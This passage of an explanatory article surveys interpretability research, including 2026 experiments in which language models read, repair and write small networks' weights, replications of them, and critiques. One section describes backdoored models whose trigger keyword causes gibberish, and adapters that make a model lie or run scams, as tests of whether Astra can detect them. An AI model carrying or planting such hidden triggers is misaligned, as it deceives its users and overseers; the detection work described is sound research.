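The researchers also have a stricter test, which they call surprise accounting. It measures in bits how unlikely each fact used in an explanation would be by chance, then adds these up. A fact with even odds counts as one bit. Here, the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them add 14 bits, the comparisons in four regions add 4, and the two near-equalities add 11 each, for a total of 40. The researchers consider a network fully understood if the total is no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. They think 40 bits plausibly meets this test, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal.

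Checking every region soon becomes impractical because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. The exact trees for rectifier networks grow in the same way. For a network with four hidden units and three inputs, which has 32 parameters and is 98.5 per cent accurate, the researchers saved work by treating nearly mirror-image parts of the network as if they were the same. The resulting estimate roughly matches the result from sampling. They believe they more or less understand this network, though they are less sure than for the smaller one. The analysis also led to a hand-built version that is 99.99 per cent accurate.

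### The network with 432 parameters

The next network the researchers studied closely has 16 hidden units, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Here they looked for units with a recognisable job. Units 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other units and approximately follow these rules:

new h₂ = φ(h₂ + h₄)

new h₄ = φ(x − h₂ − h₄)

On the sequence 3, 1, 5, 2, the rules give:

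| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The sum is the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Unit 2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. As in the Discrete Transformer's formula, the old maximum is the default, and a larger number overrides it.

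Three more units build on these two. Unit 7 computes how far the latest number falls below the maximum. Unit 6 does the same but leaves the next-to-last number out of the maximum, and unit 1 leaves out the one before that. After the sequence above, unit 7 holds 5 − 2 = 3, and unit 6 holds 3 − 2 = 1 because leaving out the 5 lowers the maximum to 3. A later step could therefore identify the 5 as the largest number and 3 as the second-largest.

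The researchers extended this idea to a hand-built network that computes all ten of these leave-one-out maximums with 99 per cent accuracy. But it does not show how the trained network does the task, because it uses 22 hidden units and most of the trained network's 16 units do not correspond to any of them. The rules for the first five trained units are also only approximate, and their errors matter more as later units build on earlier ones. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, so they are harder to analyse separately.

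The Center has therefore set a public challenge to estimate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does, and would consider success a major breakthrough.

Others have since made some progress on the same network. One analysis found that the activity of four units closely follows a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest one arrived. Another found that the network was always right when every input except the two largest was set to zero, which suggests that the smaller numbers cause its mistakes by interfering. Removing almost any unit sharply reduced accuracy, so an explanation of only five units leaves out much of what the network's accuracy depends on. Neither analysis produced the estimate that the challenge requires. Language models may offer another approach, since *Generalization,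 Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) reports that they can now work directly on the weights of small networks.

### Random weights are easier than trained ones

The Alignment Research Center has met its standard for wide networks with random weights. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that approximates the distribution of activations layer by layer, without running the network on any input. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It did especially well on rare events, and with about as much computation as *N* samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/*N* to within 30 per cent.

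The method depends on the weights being random. It assumes that activations are roughly normally distributed and corrects for the simplest departures from this. Training can create more complicated patterns that matter much more, and the method would need a way to identify which ones to track.

Depth is also a problem, even with random weights. The Center and the contest platform AIcrowd ran a competition to improve the estimates, and its first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 units. According to a contestant's account, jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running*, methods that relied only on formulas lost to carefully designed sampling. One team tried to save computation by ignoring rarely active units. But units that switched on for only about one in a thousand inputs had a large effect on later layers, and ignoring slightly too many of them doubled the error.

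## Language models that read weights

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2 November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and two colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, could read the weights of small networks directly. Astra could often tell what a network had learned to do. It also repaired a faulty network and wrote new ones without any training. If language models could read weights reliably, researchers could ask one to list a network's defaults and exceptions. So far, though, the most complete translations are of networks that a language model wrote.

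### What Astra read, repaired and wrote

In some experiments, Astra received the weights as text and had to answer in a single reply, without running code. In others, it could analyse the weights with Python or run the network. The table follows a summary in Honnibal's *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* (2026).

| Task | Weights | What Astra could use | Result |
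|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | weights as text | 4 of 4 correct |
| Name the shape an image model draws | 24,000 | weights as text | 3 of 3 correct |
| Repair a network that drives a simulated car | 172,000 | weights as text, one recorded failure | success rose from 0 to 100 per cent |
| Write networks for three video games | 20,000 | no tools | beat the longest-trained network in one game |
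| Identify a text model's training language | 7.2 million | Python | 3 of 3 correct |
| Write a network that plays Go | 1.5 million | Python, up to 50 runs | beat trained networks |
| Pick the more sycophantic of two language models | 270 million | Python | failed |
| The same, with attention patterns visible | 270 million | Python, up to 16 texts | 3 of 3 correct |
| Stop a language model from repeating itself | 800 million | Python, 50 batches of practice problems | maths score rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent |

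The game networks were trained with PPO, a standard method that adjusts a network's weights according to the rewards it earns. They played simple versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10 × 10 grid. Each network received five numbers per square, with labels such as "agent", "moving objects" and "obstacles". In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. Astra inferred that the agent was probably a paddle, and the game Breakout, because the agent's weights lay along the bottom row.

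The car had to back up before it could jump over an obstacle, and it failed in all 256 attempts. Astra changed 3.5 per cent of the trained network's weights in one reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. This repair did not require a complete reading of the weights, because Astra could have added a rule such as "back up first", strong enough to override the old behaviour, without working out how that behaviour arose.

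### The replication

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London began repeating some of these experiments the next day. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Goworek, Hickey and colleagues showed the four game networks to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, three times each. Each model named the right game all 12 times. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so they had not been guessing from the prompt alone.

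Smaller models can do some of this, but less reliably. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, reported that the model correctly identified Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout in about an hour each. Goworek and colleagues found that the same model named the right game in 50 of 132 runs, compared with 17 of 116 on shuffled weights.

Goworek and colleagues also repeated the writing experiment. Astra's new Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. The MIT researchers had reported 517 for Astra's network and 25 for one trained with PPO for 500 million steps. The PPO score is a weak baseline, because other researchers have reported about 680 for a well-tuned version of PPO, though possibly under different conditions. To check whether Astra was recalling a network from its training data, Goworek and colleagues invented two versions of the game, one with left and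 right swapped and one upside down. Astra's networks for these versions averaged 515, while its network for the standard game scored almost nothing on them.

### From weights to Python

The most detailed test of reading weights used one of the networks that Astra had written for Breakout. Goworek and colleagues gave the network's weights to Claude Opus 5.5 and, in a separate session, to Astra, and asked each to translate the network into Python. Both models also received the game's rules and source code. They could use Python to examine the weights, but could not run the network, any of its layers or the game. They therefore had to work out the network's moves from its weights, unlike TREPAN, which can query a network without limit.

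Opus 5.5 took about six minutes and Astra about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested. Over 1,000 games, the programs and the network all averaged 502.9 points.

Both models recovered the same procedure:

1. Two hidden units track which way the ball is moving.
2. Four more predict the column where it will land, allowing for bounces off the walls.
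3. The second hidden layer moves the paddle towards that column.

This is a staged test, since the first layer computes where the ball is going and the second layer uses the result. The first two steps belong to one stage, because all six units are in the first layer, where they run at the same time and can't use each other's output. The network has no connections that respond to the bricks, so it never aims the ball. It still scores points because returning the ball is enough to hit bricks eventually.

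Both readings agree with the description Astra gave of its design when it wrote the network. This is a further check on the mechanism, which even a perfect match in behaviour could leave in doubt. Astra was one of the two readers, so its agreement is less independent than that of Opus 5.5.

The models are also unlikely to have used the game's rules to write a sensible player instead of translating the weights. When the researchers removed all information about the game, both models still produced programs that matched the network in every board situation, and both worked out that the inputs formed a 10 × 10 grid. The models also translated three worse Breakout networks, written by other language models, with scores of 336, 14 and 1. Those programs matched their networks in every state tested, including the mistakes, which a program written only to play Breakout well would not have reproduced.

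Running the network was forbidden by instruction but not technically blocked. An AI agent later checked the sessions and found no violations.

### Why the Breakout network was easy to read

Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in Astra's network are nonzero, and the network uses six of the 32 units in its first layer. The weights into the second layer are in the hundreds, up to 1,000, which makes that layer's units act as switches. With a sigmoid, for example, sums of that size give an activation of almost exactly 0 or 1, so a reader can replace the unit with an if-then test without losing anything.

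Networks trained with PPO, by contrast, use nearly all of their weights, with a median size of 0.08 and none above 9. Training can also spread one distinction over many units, as it did in Bullinaria's reading network, so there may be no small group of units to translate.

Even among networks written by language models, weight size affects how well a network can be translated into exact rules. Opus 5.5 used weights of about 3 for the units that choose a move, so those units do not always switch fully on or off. Goworek and colleagues could translate its network into exact rules only for boards that can occur in a real game, whereas their translation of Astra's network also held for impossible boards.

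Goworek and colleagues conclude that Astra first designs a program and then compiles it into weights. A tool called Tracr already does the compiling mechanically for programs in RASP, a language based on the parts of a transformer. The scores of earlier models support the conclusion about Astra. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a Python program that scored 580 at Breakout, but its network scored only 31. Astra's program scored 696 and its networks averaged 457. Astra was therefore only somewhat better than Opus 5 at finding a strategy, but far better at turning one into weights.

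Astra did much worse on tasks with no obvious program to compile. Its networks for recognising handwritten digits classified 50 per cent of images correctly. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82 per cent, and training a network of the same design gives 97 per cent. Feedback helps considerably. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (2026), Toumbourou let Claude Fable 5.2 revise a different kind of network up to 50 times, showing it the error rates after each attempt, and the network reached about 90 per cent. That network was still made of hand-designed parts, such as detectors for strokes and corners, so it too would probably be easier to read than a trained one.

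### Layout without mechanics

For a trained game network, much of the answer is visible in the first layer. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (2026), Goedecke showed this with three lines of Python. For each input, the code takes the 32 weights that lead to the first hidden layer and computes their overall size:

size = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²)

Plotting these sizes on the grid gives a heatmap for each kind of object. In Breakout, the "agent" heatmap has a bright line along the bottom, where the paddle moves. In Pac-Man, the maze's corridors appear. Goedecke argues that a person could name most of the games from these heatmaps.

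The maps work because training increases the weights from squares that the paddle visits, while weights from squares where it never appears keep their small starting values, like those from the unseen letter in Ling's experiment. The heatmap therefore mainly shows where objects appeared during training, and little about what the network does with them. For example, reversing the sign of every weight could turn "move towards" into "move away", but it would leave the map unchanged.

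Astra may be doing something similar to looking at the heatmap. In *What Did Astra See?* (2026), Eam and Skye gave it a picture's colour values as a list of numbers, without the width or height, and Astra correctly guessed that the picture was the jack of spades. It can apparently find visual patterns in a long list of numbers, and the first layer of a game network contains such patterns.

Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra reads more than the layout. They trained networks on three games that the MIT researchers had not used, and asked Astra about each network three times.

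The first was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up from nine holes. The player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action that normally means "do nothing". Astra found the nine holes and named the game every time. An earlier network, with less training, had used only six of the holes, and Astra found those six. But it wrongly described the player as catching moles by stepping on them. The hitting action had the lowest bias of any action, which Astra interpreted as a sign that the network avoids it. We would also expect a low bias for an exception, an action that the network takes only when a mole is within reach. To distinguish these cases, Astra would have had to find the weights that override the bias.

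In the second game, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship while dodging its bullets. Astra correctly described an agent that moves down through moving hazards to a target on the bottom row, and it found that "up" had the same effect as doing nothing. It never identified the spaceship as the source of the hazards, and it called the game Frogger each time.

The third game gives the best evidence that Astra inferred more than the layout. The player stays on the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire shots. In one of three attempts, Astra reasoned that an agent that never changes rows should not need strong weights for "up" and "down" unless those actions did something else. It suggested, with 64 per cent confidence, that they fired at targets above and below. In the other two attempts, it described the targets as things to catch. It did not notice in any attempt that a missed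 shot wraps around the screen and can hit the player.

In this respect, exceptions are more like mechanics than layout. A map of the inputs can show that a network responds to visitors and to the time of day, but it can't show that the network turns visitors away only at night.

### Looking for a hidden trigger

A backdoor in a language model is an exception that someone planted. The model behaves normally by default, but a trigger phrase makes it do something else. Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could find a backdoor by reading weights as text, without running any code.

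The researchers trained small language models with 190 million parameters. The poisoned versions produced gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular keyword. Astra was given one clean and one poisoned model and had to identify the poisoned one. It was right in all 10 runs when the poisoned examples had been part of training from the start, and in 7 out of 10 when they were added in a short extra round of training. Random guessing would get at least 7 out of 10 right about one time in six.

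Astra did not find the trigger in any of these runs. In the ten successful runs on the first model, it mistook for the trigger a few rare tokens whose weights looked untrained in the clean model but had changed in the poisoned one. These tokens probably came from the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. As with the heatmaps, Astra had found evidence of what the training data contained, not the rule that the model learned from it. If the backdoor had produced ordinary words, even this clue might have been missing.

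A harder test used adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. Two adapters made a model lie or run a scam, and two gave it a harmless personality. Astra picked the malicious one in 23 of 32 runs. Guessing would do this well about once in 100 tries, but the runs used only four adapters, so the result may depend on peculiarities of those four. With adapters that made the model misbehave only after a keyword, Astra was right in 30 of 64 runs, no better than chance, and it never identified the keyword or the behaviour.

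The last comparison is the most relevant to exceptions. Astra could sometimes detect an adapter that changed the model's default by making it always lie, but it could not detect the same kind of change when it applied only after a trigger.

### What counts as reading

Takehi and colleagues described Astra as reading and writing weights "natively", and predicted that language models would soon take over optimising them. Honnibal objected that the post used one description for different techniques. Only the experiments with small networks used weights as text, while every experiment with a language model used Python. The best-known result, the improvement in Qwen's maths, also relied on running the model on practice problems.

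That model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, often gets stuck repeating itself. Before the repair, 93 per cent of its answers to maths problems reached the length limit. Astra compared short texts with and without repetition, found a direction in the model's activity that correlated with repetition, and subtracted it from the output of two layers. This changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the total. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the work took 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including a long service outage.

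Goedecke said that a competent researcher would have done the same. Wang, Hsu and colleagues showed in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (2026) that the edit is equivalent to activation steering, an established method of pushing a model's activity in a chosen direction. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (2026), Barry replaced most of Astra's search with two short calculations and changed only an eighth as many weights. Takehi and colleagues had themselves acknowledged that the edit removed an obstacle and did not add mathematical ability. Astra could not improve a Gemma model that rarely loops.

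In a follow-up, *A Bias in Disguise* (2026), Syed used gradients to choose which of Qwen's weights to change, and found that the chosen weights mostly read from channels whose values hardly vary. The model has no bias terms, but a weight on a nearly constant input does the same job. Adding three fixed rows of numbers to the model's activity worked as well as changing those weights. Someone who looked only for bias terms in such a model would miss any default stored this way.

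Maier (2026) separated the experiments in *Weight-Space Programming* by the strength of their evidence. The repairs and written networks were tested on hundreds or thousands of cases, but most came from a single attempt by Astra. The evidence for reading games and shapes was seven correct answers about networks whose inputs or outputs were already close to pictures. Maier also noted that writing a working network does not show that a model can understand a trained one.

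The best result in reading trained networks from the MIT experiments received less attention. Astra had to find the attention heads that copy earlier text in three small text models, and its lists matched the measured heads exactly. It used Python and a method that human researchers had already published, which is a fair objection to calling the skill superhuman. For recovering rules, the accuracy of the answers matters more. But researchers already know how to recognise a copying head, whereas an unknown exception has no such signature.

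### A fair test

A fair test would use networks trained by gradient descent on rules that the experimenters know, with nothing in the layout to reveal the answer. Suppose an office door checks each visitor for ten yes-or-no features, grouped into five separate pairs, and admits everyone except those who have both features in a pair. If each feature is present in a tenth of visitors, independently of the others, each of the five exceptions applies to about 1 per cent of visitors.

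The experimenters would train many networks on the same people but with different pairings. All ten features would then matter equally, so the pairings would show only in how the network combines the features, not in a heatmap of the first layer. There are 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 945 possible pairings, so even one or two completely correct answers would be hard to explain by luck. The features should have numbers instead of names, in random order, so that the reader could not guess which combinations are plausible.

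Before giving the language model the weights, the experimenters would have to check that each network had learned all five exceptions, since high accuracy did not guarantee this for Bench-Capon's networks. The language model would then write a program from the weights alone, and the experimenters would measure the program's fidelity on each exception separately. They could make some pairs rarer than others to see whether the language model misses the rarer ones first.

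The reader should also identify which weights implement a particular exception. To test the claimed mechanism as well as the behaviour, experimenters could remove those weights. The network should then admit people covered by the exception, without changing its other answers. As a control, experimenters could shuffle only the later layers. If the reader's answer stayed the same, that answer would not depend on how the network uses its hidden units.

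Researchers could put the same rules into a network written by a language model, a sparse trained network and an ordinary trained network. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes how to produce the sparse kind by forcing most weights to zero during training. If a language model could recover the rules from the weights of the written and sparse networks but not the ordinary one, the difficulty would lie in how training spreads a rule over many weights. If it also failed on the sparse network, fewer connections would not be enough to make a trained exception readable.
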